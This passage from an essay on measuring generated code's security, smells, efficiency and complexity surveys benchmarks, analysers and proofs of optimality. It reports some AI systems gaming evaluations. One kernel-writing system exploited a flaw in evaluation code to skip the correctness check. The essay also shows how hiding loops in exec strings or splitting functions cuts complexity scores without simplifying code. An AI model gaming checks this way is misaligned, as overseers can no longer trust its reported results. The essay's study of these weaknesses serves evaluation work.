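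A clean report becomes even weaker evidence once someone has used the analyser to improve the code. Lunghi and colleagues ran an analyser while a model was writing code. In one of their methods, whenever the analyser gave a warning, the system deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the warning to the prompt, and let the model continue. They compared several analyser-guided methods with unguided generation on RiskyPy, a set of tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag the solutions. The share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. A separate judge, which the researchers had validated against human labels, found a significant gain in security in only two of them.

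Liu and colleagues built the security part of CodePrefBench, the preference data in the first section, from 351 Python vulnerabilities detected by the analysers of CyberSecEval, an early security benchmark. GPT-4o rewrote each program, and the researchers accepted the repair if the same analysers no longer reported anything. The 207 pairs that remained contain only vulnerabilities that these tools can detect, and some of the repairs may have removed the detected pattern without removing the fault. Yin and colleagues also used CyberSecEval to test their models, which scored between 70.2% and 77.4% before any extra training. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) report in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* that CyberSecEval's detector finds 79% of the vulnerabilities that people find by hand, and that the benchmark doesn't check whether the code works.

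### Tests that attempt the attack

A security test attacks the running program and checks for damage. To test the duplicate service, one could request `numbers.txt; touch marker` and check whether a file called `marker` appears. The test needs no list of sources and sinks, and any repair that works will pass. *SoK*, a survey of secure code generation (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes an analyser's label, which is a property of the checker, from the result of an attack, which is a property of the code.

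Like other tests, an attack can prove that a program is flawed but not that it is secure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) treats the share of programs that pass as an upper bound on security, because a failed attack leaves every other malicious input untested. Yu and colleagues measured part of this overestimate by writing three variants of the exploit for each of 40 tasks, for example by encoding the malicious text differently. The variants broke 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original exploit.

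Security tests also need to be paired with functional tests, because a service that refuses every request can pass the security tests without working. Models sometimes make a milder version of this mistake, removing a vulnerability along with behaviour the task requires. In one command-injection task that Patir and colleagues describe, the program had to run `ls -1`, which lists the files in a directory. After criticising its own code, a model replaced the command with a filesystem directory iterator, which goes through the entries one by one. This removed the vulnerability, but the program no longer ran the required command.

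CWEval tests whether short functions both work and are secure. Its 119 tasks cover 31 weaknesses in five languages, and the task descriptions don't mention security. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran it on 32 models with 100 samples per task. In every model family, the newest version wrote working, secure code more often than the oldest. The share of code that worked but was insecure still ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

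Progress was uneven across weaknesses. Almost every model wrote code that logged text without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. Several newer models also introduced a flaw in a search task. Their code treated the user's search term as a regular expression, a type of search pattern that an attacker can write to keep the processor busy for a very long time. Older models had avoided this by using plain text matching.

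The design of a library can affect the security of generated code as much as the model does. One task requires a program to verify a signed token, and a secure solution must specify which signing algorithm it accepts. Of the models' working solutions, 73% were insecure in Go but only 4% in Python, where the library decodes a token only if the programmer names the algorithm.

Larger tasks have proved harder. *BaxBench* has models write complete web backends, the server-side part of a web application, and runs exploits against the programs that pass its functional tests. In its original evaluation, the exploits succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. *SecCodePLT* also sorts programs into failing, working but insecure, and working and secure, across 44 categories of risk.

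*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents LSCBench, which is built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The researchers removed the vulnerable code from each project and asked coding agents to write it again from a description that never mentions security. Each vulnerability gives three tasks: rewriting a function, a file or a large part of the project. They kept a security test only if the vulnerable code failed it and the repaired code passed. The vulnerable code also had to fail when the lines of the repair were pasted in as comments, which rules out tests that only search the text for certain words.

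Yu and colleagues built a similar set of 145 tasks to find out how the project code a model sees affects what it writes. In their baseline condition, the model saw only the file it had to complete.

| Benchmark | System | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval (Santos de Moura and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% |
| CWEval (Patir and colleagues) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini as a coding agent | 96.6% | 91.6% |
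| *BaxBench* (Patir and colleagues) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini as a coding agent | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| LSCBench (Wu, Ge and colleagues) | Six coding agents | 73.6% to 91.3% | 16.4% to 25.1% |
| *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu and colleagues) | Six models, baseline condition | 56.9% | 12.6% |

Every task in the two benchmarks with the lowest figures comes from a place where human programmers had already made a serious mistake, and Wu, Ge and colleagues favoured the vulnerabilities that were hardest to fix. The figures therefore don't estimate how much everyday model-written code is insecure, but they do show that passing functional tests is weak evidence of security at such places. Claude Fable 5, the strongest model on LSCBench, wrote code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of the tasks.

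Part of the problem is that the original prompts didn't ask for secure code. Wu, Ge and colleagues added a sentence to each task asking for code that was also secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. For three of the four models they retested, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose by 15 to 21 percentage points, with little change in the share that worked. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 46.2%, so most of its programs still failed at least one of the two test suites.

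The surrounding code also affects whether agents write secure code. Sun and colleagues gave agents identical tasks in pairs of C and C++ projects that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. The share of secure answers was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the existing code was insecure. When the researchers later asked the agents to review code into which they had copied a vulnerability, the agents found it in 69.9% of cases.

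### Proofs that rule out one kind of attack

One could prove that the repaired duplicate service never lets text from a request reach a shell. Anthropic's proofs for open-source libraries, described in the previous section, similarly show that no input up to a certain size can cause a crash or a memory error.

Verification tools can also find faults on a large scale. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study that applied formal verification to 331,000 C programs written by nine models and found that at least 62.07% were vulnerable.

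A security property can be proved only after someone specifies it. A proof that no request reaches a shell doesn't cover which files a visitor may read. To verify that, a person has to write down who may see what, and most projects have no such document in a form that a verifier could use. Models do worst on weaknesses that depend on such rules. In LSCBench, 34.3% of attempts produced working, secure programs when the risk was a memory error, which a programmer can usually prevent with a local check. The figure was 0.7% when the risk was exposing private information, which a programmer can't identify from the code alone.

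### Smells, from intuition to rules

Kent Beck coined the term "code smell" while helping Martin Fowler with *Refactoring* (1999), a book about improving the structure of working code. Their list of smells includes duplicated code, long methods, large classes and long lists of parameters. They declined to set exact limits on length because, in their experience, no set of metrics could match informed human intuition. In this original sense, a smell is a reason to look more closely, and a person then decides whether there is a problem.

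Pylint applies fixed rules instead. Here is one more way to find duplicates, this time in a stream of items that arrive one by one:

```python
def is_repeat(item, seen=set()):
    if item in seen:
        return True
    seen.add(item)
    return False
```

Python creates the default set once, when it defines the function, and every later call shares it. The set therefore keeps earlier items between calls, which works for a single stream. If the same program then checks a second stream, any item that also appeared in the first counts as a repeat. Pylint inspects each function definition in the syntax tree and warns of a "dangerous default value" here because a set can change. It does this without tracing any data or determining whether the program will ever check a second stream.

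Other Pylint rules set numerical limits. By default, the tool warns about a function with more than 12 branches or more than five arguments, and a project can change both limits. A third group enforces conventions, such as docstrings and naming styles. SonarQube, which analyses many programming languages, reports similar patterns, including duplicated blocks, commented-out code and functions with overly complex control flow.

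Developers don't see every smell as a problem. For *Do They Really Smell Bad?* (2014), Palomba, Bavota and colleagues showed people pieces of code from three systems, some with smells and some without, and asked whether each had a design problem. The participants included the systems' own developers, developers from industry and students. They generally saw long or complex code as a problem, but several other catalogued smells seldom worried them.

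Yin and colleagues ran Pylint on solutions to 500 programming puzzles by six models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Before any extra training, Pylint found no smells in between 75.6% and 85.7% of each model's correct solutions. These models are small and now dated, and some of the figures rest on little data. For example, the smallest model, with a clean rate of 80.0%, solved only seven of the 500 puzzles.

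The rates also depend on which rules were enabled. Short puzzle solutions seldom have the docstrings that Pylint checks for by default, so clean rates of around 80% suggest that the count excluded at least some convention warnings. With every rule enabled, the rates for the same programs would probably have been far lower.

### Whether zero warnings is the best possible value

Yin and colleagues place security and smells among the properties with a verifiable optimum. Two facts support this: a count of warnings can't fall below zero, and an analyser gives the same yes-or-no answer every time if nobody changes the tool or its rules. Lunghi and colleagues had to freeze a copy of Semgrep's 225 rules to keep the answers repeatable. Repeatable answers are enough to label preference pairs consistently. Yin and colleagues built 9,077 smell pairs, each matching a program that had a given smell with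 one that had none.

But the label shows only that one tool, with one set of rules, gave no warnings. A different tool may make a different method look best. Yu and colleagues ranked the same prompting methods by analyser warnings and again by exploits, and the two rankings agreed only moderately. Methods whose code contained defensive-looking patterns scored better with the analysers, whether or not those patterns stopped the attack.

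Correctness also depends on a specification, but an analyser's rules come from people who have never seen the task, and the rules sometimes contradict it. The *BaxBench* tasks require a server to accept connections from other machines by listening on the address 0.0.0.0, which a Semgrep rule flags as a risk. When Lunghi and colleagues passed this warning to models, the models removed the address in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. The resulting servers were unreachable and failed their functional tests. For these tasks, a program with zero warnings from that rule set can't be correct.

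Whether code is secure also depends on where and by whom it is used. The repaired duplicate service is harmless on a programmer's own laptop, where the only user can already read every file, but it could leak private data on a public website. One of Yu and colleagues' cases comes from OpenEMR, a medical records system, where a page for amending a patient's record has to check for a specific permission. That permission appears only in another part of the project, not in the task description. Some models wrote code that let any logged-in user amend the record. Others wrote code that required administrator rights, which locked out the clinicians who were supposed to use the page. Both versions contain an access check, so recognising that they are wrong requires knowing the hospital's policy.

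For these reasons, some researchers treat security as a matter of degree. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) argues that analysers mostly match surface patterns and miss vulnerabilities that depend on other code or on run-time conditions. The researchers use examples of better and worse code to train a model that scores security the same way it scores readability. Such a score can rank two programs that both have clean reports, but no score is high enough to show that a program is secure.

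A narrower version of Yin and colleagues' claim does hold for security. If someone names the weakness and states what an attacker can do, a proof that the attack is impossible can show that a program has reached the best value. Clean reports and failed attacks are partial evidence for the same conclusion.

Smells involve no such hidden fact for a proof to establish. A missing docstring breaks a convention, and a team that doesn't follow the convention loses nothing by ignoring the warning. The rule about branches fits the classification less well, because it limits complexity, which Yin and colleagues place in the opposite group. A function with 13 branches has a smell only because someone set the limit at 12. If a project raises the limit to 15, the same function counts as optimal with no change to its code.

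The label would still be worth considering if developers agreed with it. Yin and colleagues asked ten professional engineers whether the measures of complexity and conciseness matched their own judgement. They did not ask about Pylint's warnings, which they already considered objective enough.

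## Efficiency: easy to compare, hard to show optimal

Measuring two programs is enough to compare their efficiency, although different measures can rank them differently. Showing that a program is as efficient as possible requires a proof or an exhaustive search.

### Time, instructions, memory and growth

Wall-clock time is the time a user waits, and it is the noisiest measure. Processors slow down when they get hot, and a program's data may already be in fast memory on a second run. The documentation for Python's `timeit` module suggests looking at the minimum of several runs, because slower runs usually reflect interference from other processes. Repetition doesn't remove every error. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (2009), Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues changed the size of the Unix environment variables, which shifts a program's data in memory. That alone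 could determine whether a compiler optimisation appeared to speed a program up or slow it down. Paul and colleagues warn that running times also make a noisy training signal unless the code runs in a tightly controlled emulated environment.

Instruction counts vary much less between runs, but they give every instruction the same weight, even though reading a value from main memory can take hundreds of times as long as adding two numbers. A set spreads its entries over a large table, so a program that looks things up in a big set may execute few instructions and still spend much of its time waiting for memory. Splitting a job across eight processor cores usually adds instructions but shortens the running time.

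The fastest program is often not the one that uses the least memory. For a million different numbers in standard 64-bit Python, `check_pairs` needs almost no extra memory, the sorted copy in `check_sorted` takes about 8 MB, and the finished set in `check_set` takes about 32 MB. Paul and colleagues score speed and memory as separate criteria.

The growth of the work with input size doesn't depend on the machine at all. It ignores constant factors, however, so it can't say which function is faster on a list of five elements. It also depends on whether the analyst considers average or worst-case inputs. The set-based functions take time proportional to the length of the list only on average, and it is easy to build a list that defeats them:

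```python
M = 2**61 - 1
awkward = [k * M for k in range(1, 10_001)]
```

Python stores a value in a set at a position determined by the value's hash, a number computed from the value. In 64-bit Python the hash of a positive whole number is its remainder after division by 2^61 − 1, so every element of `awkward` has the hash 0, and Python has to compare each new element with all the earlier ones. Sorting this list is fast because it is already in order, which Python's sorting method detects in a single pass.

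| List of 10,000 whole numbers, in ascending order | `check_pairs` | `check_sorted` | `check_seen` | `check_set` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 49,995,000 comparisons | About 20,000 comparisons | 10,000 lookups and insertions | 10,000 insertions |
| The same, but with the first two elements equal | 1 comparison | About 10,000 comparisons | 2 lookups | 10,000 insertions |
| `awkward` | 49,995,000 comparisons | About 20,000 comparisons | At least 99 million comparisons | At least 49,995,000 comparisons |

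No function is best in all three rows, so a benchmark's ranking depends partly on which inputs it uses. The efficiency pairs in CodePrefBench come from EvalPerf, a set of 121 tasks with inputs designed to put the programs under load. Liu and colleagues chose programs three places apart in each task's ranking by speed, so that the difference would be clear. But the developers who judged these pairs had very high confidence in only 11.3% of their answers, compared with 31.8% for correctness, where they could test the code by hand.

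### Proving a minimum for twelve elements

We can prove a minimum once we fix which operations count. Suppose a duplicate checker may only test whether two elements are equal, and the list has 12 elements, which form 66 pairs. If the function returns `False` without testing one of the pairs, those two elements could be equal without changing the result of any test it made. It therefore needs all 66 tests before it can return `False`, and `check_pairs` uses exactly 66. By this measure `check_pairs` is optimal, even though it is the slowest of the four functions on most long lists.

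If the function can also test which of two elements is larger, it needs fewer steps. Before returning `False`, it must compare every pair of elements that are adjacent in sorted order, since any such pair it skipped might be equal. Those comparisons determine the order of the whole list, so this kind of duplicate checker needs as many comparisons in the worst case as sorting does.

Twelve different elements can arrive in 12! = 479,001,600 orders. A comparison has two outcomes, so c comparisons can distinguish at most 2^c orders, and

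$$2^c \ge 12! \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c \ge \lceil \log_2 12! \rceil = \lceil 28.84 \rceil = 29$$

This shows that 28 comparisons are too few, but not that 29 are enough. With 29 there are 536,870,912 possible sequences of outcomes, only 12% more than the number of orders. Nearly every comparison would have to split the remaining orders almost in half, which may not be possible. In 1964 Mark Wells found by exhaustive computer search that no method sorts 12 elements with 29 comparisons. A method that Ford and Johnson published in 1959 needs 30, so 30 is the minimum.

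*Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (Stober and Weiß, 2022) explains how such a search works. Each position in the search records what the comparisons so far have shown about the order. A position is solvable if some next comparison leads to a solvable position whatever the result. The program abandons a position with r comparisons left if more than 2^r orders are still possible, and it treats two positions as identical if renaming the elements or reversing the whole order turns one into the other.

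Stober and Weiß added a partial search backwards from the sorted list, which helps the forward search discard positions sooner. For 13 elements, this reduced the number of positions from 2,032,125 to 254,574. They proved that 16, 17 and 18 elements need 46, 50 and 54 comparisons, which completed the exact values up to 22 elements. Donald Knuth had conjectured that 45 comparisons, the minimum given by the counting argument, would be enough for 16 elements.

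The minimum changes again if the comparisons have to be the same for every input. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the values at two positions and swaps them if they are out of order. This suits hardware and code without branches, because the positions compared never depend on earlier results. Jannis Harder showed by computer search in 2020 that a network for 12 elements needs 39 steps.

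None of these figures is a minimum running time. `check_set` never compares two elements to see which is larger, so the limit of 30 doesn't apply to it.

### Searching every short program

Superoptimisation applies exhaustive search to machine code. A compiler improves code by applying rules known to be useful. A superoptimiser tries all sequences of one instruction, then all sequences of two, and so on, until it finds one that performs the required computation. If the search has covered every shorter sequence, the result is the shortest possible.

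Henry Massalin introduced the idea in *Superoptimizer* (1987). One of the programs it found computes the sign of a number x, giving −1, 0 or 1, on the Motorola 68000 processor. Most programmers would write this with two tests and two jumps. Massalin's search found four instructions and no jumps, by using X, a one-bit flag in which the processor keeps the carry from the last addition or subtraction:

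```
add.l  d0,d0   ; double x, which moves its sign bit into X
subx.l d1,d1   ; d1 = -1 if x was negative, otherwise 0
negx.l d0      ; X = 0 if x was 0, otherwise 1
addx.l d1,d1   ; d1 = 2 * d1 + X
```

For a negative x, the last line computes −2 + 1 = −1. For a positive x it computes 0 + 1, and for zero it computes 0 + 0.

The search needs a way to check that a sequence is correct. Massalin's program ran candidates on test inputs, so a wrong sequence could in principle pass. Later superoptimisers use a solver to prove that the new sequence and the original always give the same result. This is feasible for short code without loops, and the resulting sequence is provably correct and provably the shortest that can be built from the instructions included in the search. It may not be the fastest, since one slow instruction can take longer than several quick ones.

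Exhaustive search is practical only for short programs because the number of possible sequences grows so quickly with length. With 100 instructions to choose from, there are 100 million sequences of length four and 10^20 of length ten. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need about 3,000 years to check all those of length ten. STOKE, a superoptimiser from 2013, handles longer code by making random changes and keeping those that help. It often produces more efficient code than a compiler, but its best program isn't guaranteed to be optimal because it skips most of the possibilities.

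### Why there is no general test

Some tasks have no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967 in what is now called the speedup theorem. For any computable amount of improvement, such as from t steps to log t steps, Blum constructed a task for which every program can be improved by that amount on all but finitely many inputs. The improved program can then be improved in the same way, without end. Blum built these tasks for the proof, and nobody has shown that any everyday programming task behaves this way. But the theorem does rule out a general method that finds the fastest program for any task.

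Even the growth rate of a program's running time is undecidable in general, which can be shown with a construction like the one in the proof of Rice's theorem. Suppose a function takes a list of n elements, simulates n steps of some program `a`, and then does pointless work proportional to n² if `a` has halted by then. Its running time is quadratic for long lists if `a` ever halts, and linear if it doesn't.

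Practical obstacles matter more for ordinary code. The fastest program on one processor may not be the fastest on another with a smaller cache. Which program is fastest also depends on the mix of inputs, which few projects have written down. If that mix is a short list of known inputs, a program that looks up stored answers in a table will be faster than any program that actually solves the problem.

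For most tasks, the best proven lower limit on running time is little more than the time it takes to read the input, and the best known method takes much longer. Computer scientists have often relied on conjectures about the true limit.

### Optimality that rested on a conjecture

3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than 0. A stronger version, SETH, is that as the conditions are allowed to involve more variables, the time required gets arbitrarily close to that of trying every combination.

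Researchers derived limits for many other problems from these assumptions. Lance Fortnow listed some of them in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity. One limit concerns cliques, groups of points in a network that are all connected to each other. The obvious way to find a clique of k points among n is to try every group of k, which takes on the order of n^k steps. If ETH were true, this method would be essentially optimal.

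In October 2026 OpenAI proved that ETH is false, and SETH fell with it. Its algorithm solves 3-SAT in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

where m is the number of conditions. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, which is what ETH said could not happen. Nobody's clique-finding program became slower that day, and the obvious method may still be optimal. Fortnow notes that the failure of the hypotheses doesn't make their consequences false. But a claim of optimality that depended on ETH is now an open question.

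Ten years earlier, Fortnow had defended such assumptions in a Computational Complexity post, *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He conceded that SETH might be false but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. One of his examples was edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The standard method takes quadratic time, and SETH had been the reason to think that no method could do much better.

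Other conjectures were disproved directly. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero, and the standard method takes on the order of n² steps. Many researchers believed that no algorithm could lower the exponent below 2. Anthropic found one that takes n^1.9992 steps, and another that finds the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in a network in n^2.9995 steps instead of n³. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) wrote up both results in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Within weeks, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different method for 3SUM and extended it to sums of any larger odd number of elements.

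Between 15 and 20 other problems were known to be equivalent to 3SUM in this respect, so they now have faster algorithms too, according to the Computational Complexity post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Gasarch suggests there conjecturing that 3SUM can't be solved with an exponent below 1.5, though he acknowledges that an AI system might disprove this by finding an algorithm with a slightly lower exponent.

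The practical effect is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, n² is only 1.7% larger than n^1.9992, and the constant factors that these formulas leave out could easily cancel the gain. The 3-SAT algorithm is even less practical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of it will beat existing solvers. A method can therefore remain the fastest in practice even after it is shown not to have the best possible rate of growth.

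### Faster algorithms found by machine search

AI systems have also used search to improve code that people run every day. AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, learned to build sorting routines one machine instruction at a time, with rewards for correct output and speed. Its routine for sorting three elements has 17 instructions, one fewer than the human version it replaced. The LLVM project added the new routines to its standard C++ library. DeepMind reported that they were up to 70% faster on short lists and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 elements. Programmers had worked on this code and used it for years without any sign that a shorter version existed.

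AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program and an automatic scorer to select which to keep. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record, 49, came from applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. This record also depends on which methods are allowed. A 1968 method by Shmuel Winograd also needs 48 multiplications, but it works only if a × b equals b × a, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. AlphaEvolve's method can therefore be applied to a large matrix by treating blocks of it as single entries, while Winograd's can't.

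For large matrices, researchers compare methods by an exponent, ω, such that multiplying two n×n matrices takes about n^ω operations. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) lists the records:

| Year | Source | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| – | Schoolbook method | 3 |
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.376 |
| 2024 | Alman, Duan and colleagues | 2.371339 |
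| August 2026 | Google DeepMind's AI-based optimiser | 2.371177 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 |

OpenAI's result lowered the exponent by 0.12, after the previous 36 years of work had lowered it by only 0.005. Someone looking at this list in September 2026, before the result, might well have thought that the exponent was close to its limit. The result came with a proof in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

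Gasarch wrote in October that 2.25 was a plausible final value because it is a neat number. The same reasoning had just failed for multiplying two n-digit binary numbers. The best known method took on the order of n log n steps, which also looked like a natural limit, until OpenAI lowered the power of log n from 1 to very slightly below 1. Other contributors have since lowered it to 1 − 2^−14.38. For billion-digit numbers, this saves about one step in 6,000, again ignoring constant factors.

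In November OpenAI released a 111-page paper disproving the long-standing conjecture that the exponent for matrix multiplication could be brought down to about 2, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Any method that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). The exponent 2.25 is therefore optimal for such methods. The proof doesn't cover methods that work on the individual bits of the numbers, so a faster one could still exist.

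Knowing the best exponent doesn't identify the best program. For 4×4 matrices, the new lower limit is only 12 multiplications or divisions, so it can't show whether 48 is the minimum. It also doesn't show in what order a program should read its data from memory, which often determines how fast matrix code runs.

### What benchmarks use in place of an optimum

Efficiency benchmarks compare a model's code with existing code because the optimum is unknown. Paul and colleagues cite several studies in which model-written code was less efficient than developers' code, and attribute this to how little work has gone into optimising running time.

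Two benchmarks from 2025 compare an agent's patch with an optimisation that an expert developer made in a real software project. GSO gives the agent a codebase and a performance test. The agent's patch succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the expert's, so a score of 1 means the speedups are equal, and a faster patch can score above 1. KernelBench, also from 2025, covers kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). It measures the share of kernels that are correct and faster, by a chosen factor, than the standard version in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

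| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference | Result at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 optimisations in 10 codebases | An expert's patch | Agents succeeded on under 5% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 optimisations in 9 Python projects | An expert's patch | Agents averaged under 0.15 of the expert's speedup |
| KernelBench | 250 machine-learning operations | PyTorch's version | Models matched or beat it on under 20% |

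These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about current ones. They also don't show how much further the code could have been improved. An expert's patch is what one developer achieved before moving on to other work, and some patches miss obvious improvements. Reaching 100% on GSO would show only that a model keeps up with such patches. PyTorch's version is an even weaker reference for unusual combinations of operations, because its developers tuned the common ones.

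Timing tests can also reward code that is fast only because it skips the required computation. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced large speedups from a system that writes GPU kernels, then withdrew some of the claims after outsiders found that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check.

For some kernels, the hardware sets a limit on speed that anyone can calculate. An Nvidia H100 GPU, for example, can move about 3.35 terabytes per second to and from its memory. To add two arrays of a billion 4-byte numbers, a kernel has to read 8 GB and write 4 GB, which takes at least 12/3,350 of a second, or about 3.6 milliseconds. If a kernel takes 3.7 milliseconds, no other kernel can be more than about 3% faster. That comes close to a checkable optimum, but only for this operation taken alone. If the next step in the program can use each sum as soon as the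 GPU computes it, a kernel that combines both steps doesn't have to write the 4 GB of sums to memory, and the limit no longer applies.

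## Complexity and conciseness: exact counts that stand in for readability

Unlike speed, complexity and length depend only on a program's text, so a tool can compute both exactly and get the same answer every time. Developers like simple, short code because they expect it to be easier to read and change, but neither count directly measures how easy code is to read or change.

### Counting paths, nesting and tokens

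Thomas McCabe defined cyclomatic complexity in 1976 using a program's control-flow graph. Each node of the graph is a step in the program, and an edge leads from each step to every step that can come next. If the graph has E edges, N nodes and P separate pieces (one, for a single function), the complexity is

$$M = E - N + 2P$$

The graph of `check_pairs` has six nodes: the outer loop, the inner loop, the comparison, `return True`, `return False` and the exit. Two edges leave each of the first three nodes, and one edge leads from each `return` to the exit. That makes eight edges, so M = 8 − 6 + 2 = 4. The graph of `check_set` has one edge, from a `return` to the exit, so M = 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. No function can score lower, because connecting N nodes takes at least N − 1 edges.

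In practice, tools count the decisions in the code and add 1. Radon's *Introduction to Code Metrics*, part of the documentation for the tool Yin and colleagues used, lists what counts as a decision in Python. Each loop, `if`, `elif`, `except` branch, comprehension, and boolean operator (`and` or `or`) adds 1, while `else` and `finally` add nothing.

McCabe intended his metric to show how much testing a program needs. He reasoned that if a function has fewer tests than its complexity score, either tests are missing or the function could be simpler. The metric ignores how deeply branches are nested and how data moves through the code. *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) cites the software-metrics researchers Fenton and Bieman, who consider the metric useful for predicting how hard code is to test and maintain, but unsuitable as a general measure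 of complexity.

SonarSource, the company behind SonarQube, introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to account for nesting. A function starts at 0. Each loop or condition adds 1, plus 1 for every level of nesting around it. In `check_pairs` the outer loop adds 1, the inner loop 2 and the `if` 3, for a total of 6. A function with three `if` statements in a row would score only 3, although both functions have a cyclomatic complexity of 4.

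Tools count boolean operators differently. SonarSource's rules add 1 for a whole sequence such as `a and b and c`. The version in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) adds 1 for each operator, so the same condition adds 2.

Token length depends on the tokenizer. Python's own tokenizer treats every name, number and symbol as one token. A language model's tokenizer uses fragments of text learned from data, so a long variable name may take several tokens, and two models can give different lengths for the same program. Counting lines is worse because the result changes with the layout. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* reformats every program to the same 80-column style before counting lines.

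The token counts below use Python's own tokens and leave out line breaks and indentation.

| Function | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| `check_pairs` | 4 | 6 | 47 |
| `check_sorted` | 3 | 3 | 42 |
| `check_seen` | 3 | 3 | 31 |
| `check_set` | 1 | 0 | 19 |

### Minimum length and minimum complexity

For length, there is a proof that no general method can find the minimum. In 1965 Andrey Kolmogorov proposed measuring the complexity of a text by the length of the shortest program that prints it. This is now called Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose someone had a function `K` that computed it for any text. They could then write this program:

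```python
for text in all_texts():      # every possible text, shortest first
    if K(text) > 1_000_000:
        print(text)
        break
```

Only finitely many programs have a million characters or fewer, so some texts require a longer program, and the loop will eventually print one of them. But the program above, including the code for `K` and `all_texts`, would presumably be much shorter than a million characters, so it would have printed a text that no program of its length can print, which is a contradiction. If the code for `K` were very long, raising the limit would restore the contradiction, because each extra digit multiplies the limit by ten. So `K` can't exist. Printing a given text is a programming task, so no method can find the shortest program for every task.

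Trying all the shorter programs doesn't get around this, because no general method can tell which of them will ever stop (the halting problem).

Gregory Chaitin also showed that a formal system that proves only true statements can't prove any program beyond a certain length to be the shortest one for its task. If it could, someone could write a small program that searches the system's proofs until it finds one about a program longer than itself, then runs that longer program. The small program would do the same job in less code, so the proof would be wrong. A function as short as `check_set` may fall below that length, and an exhaustive search like a superoptimiser's might determine whether it is the shortest.

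Cyclomatic complexity is the opposite case. Anyone can recognise the minimum score of 1, and every Python task that has a solution also has one that scores 1:

```python
def check_hidden(items):
    scope = {}
    exec(SOURCE, scope)       # SOURCE holds the text of check_pairs
    return scope["check_pairs"](items)
```

The function uses `exec`, which Pylint warns about, to run `check_pairs` from a string. A tool that counts decisions doesn't look inside strings, so it finds none. Code for any such task can therefore reach the same checkable optimum as `check_set`, but that optimum is useless as a goal because hiding the loops makes nothing simpler. `check_set` benefits from the same effect to a lesser degree, because its loop over the list is inside Python's own code for sets.

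### Lower scores without simpler code

In code golf, programmers compete to solve a task in as few characters as possible. A favourite task is FizzBuzz: print the numbers from 1 to 100, but print "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. Here is a plain solution, followed by a golfed one:

```python
for n in range(1, 101):
    if n % 15 == 0:
        print("FizzBuzz")
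    elif n % 3 == 0:
        print("Fizz")
    elif n % 5 == 0:
        print("Buzz")
    else:
        print(n)
```

```python
for i in range(100):print(i%3//2*'Fizz'+i%5//4*'Buzz'or i+1)
```

The golfed program scores better on both metrics. It has 30 tokens and a complexity of 3, while the plain program has 49 tokens and a complexity of 5. But to follow the golfed program, a reader has to notice that `i` is one less than the number to print, that `i%3//2` is 1 only when that number is a multiple of 3, that multiplying text by 0 gives an empty string, and that `or` then supplies the number.

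Splitting functions is a more acceptable way for coding agents to lower a complexity score. Suppose a function has ten decisions, for a score of 11. Moving five of them into a helper function leaves two functions that score 6 each. The code still has ten decisions, and the total score has risen from 11 to 12, but neither function exceeds a limit of 6.

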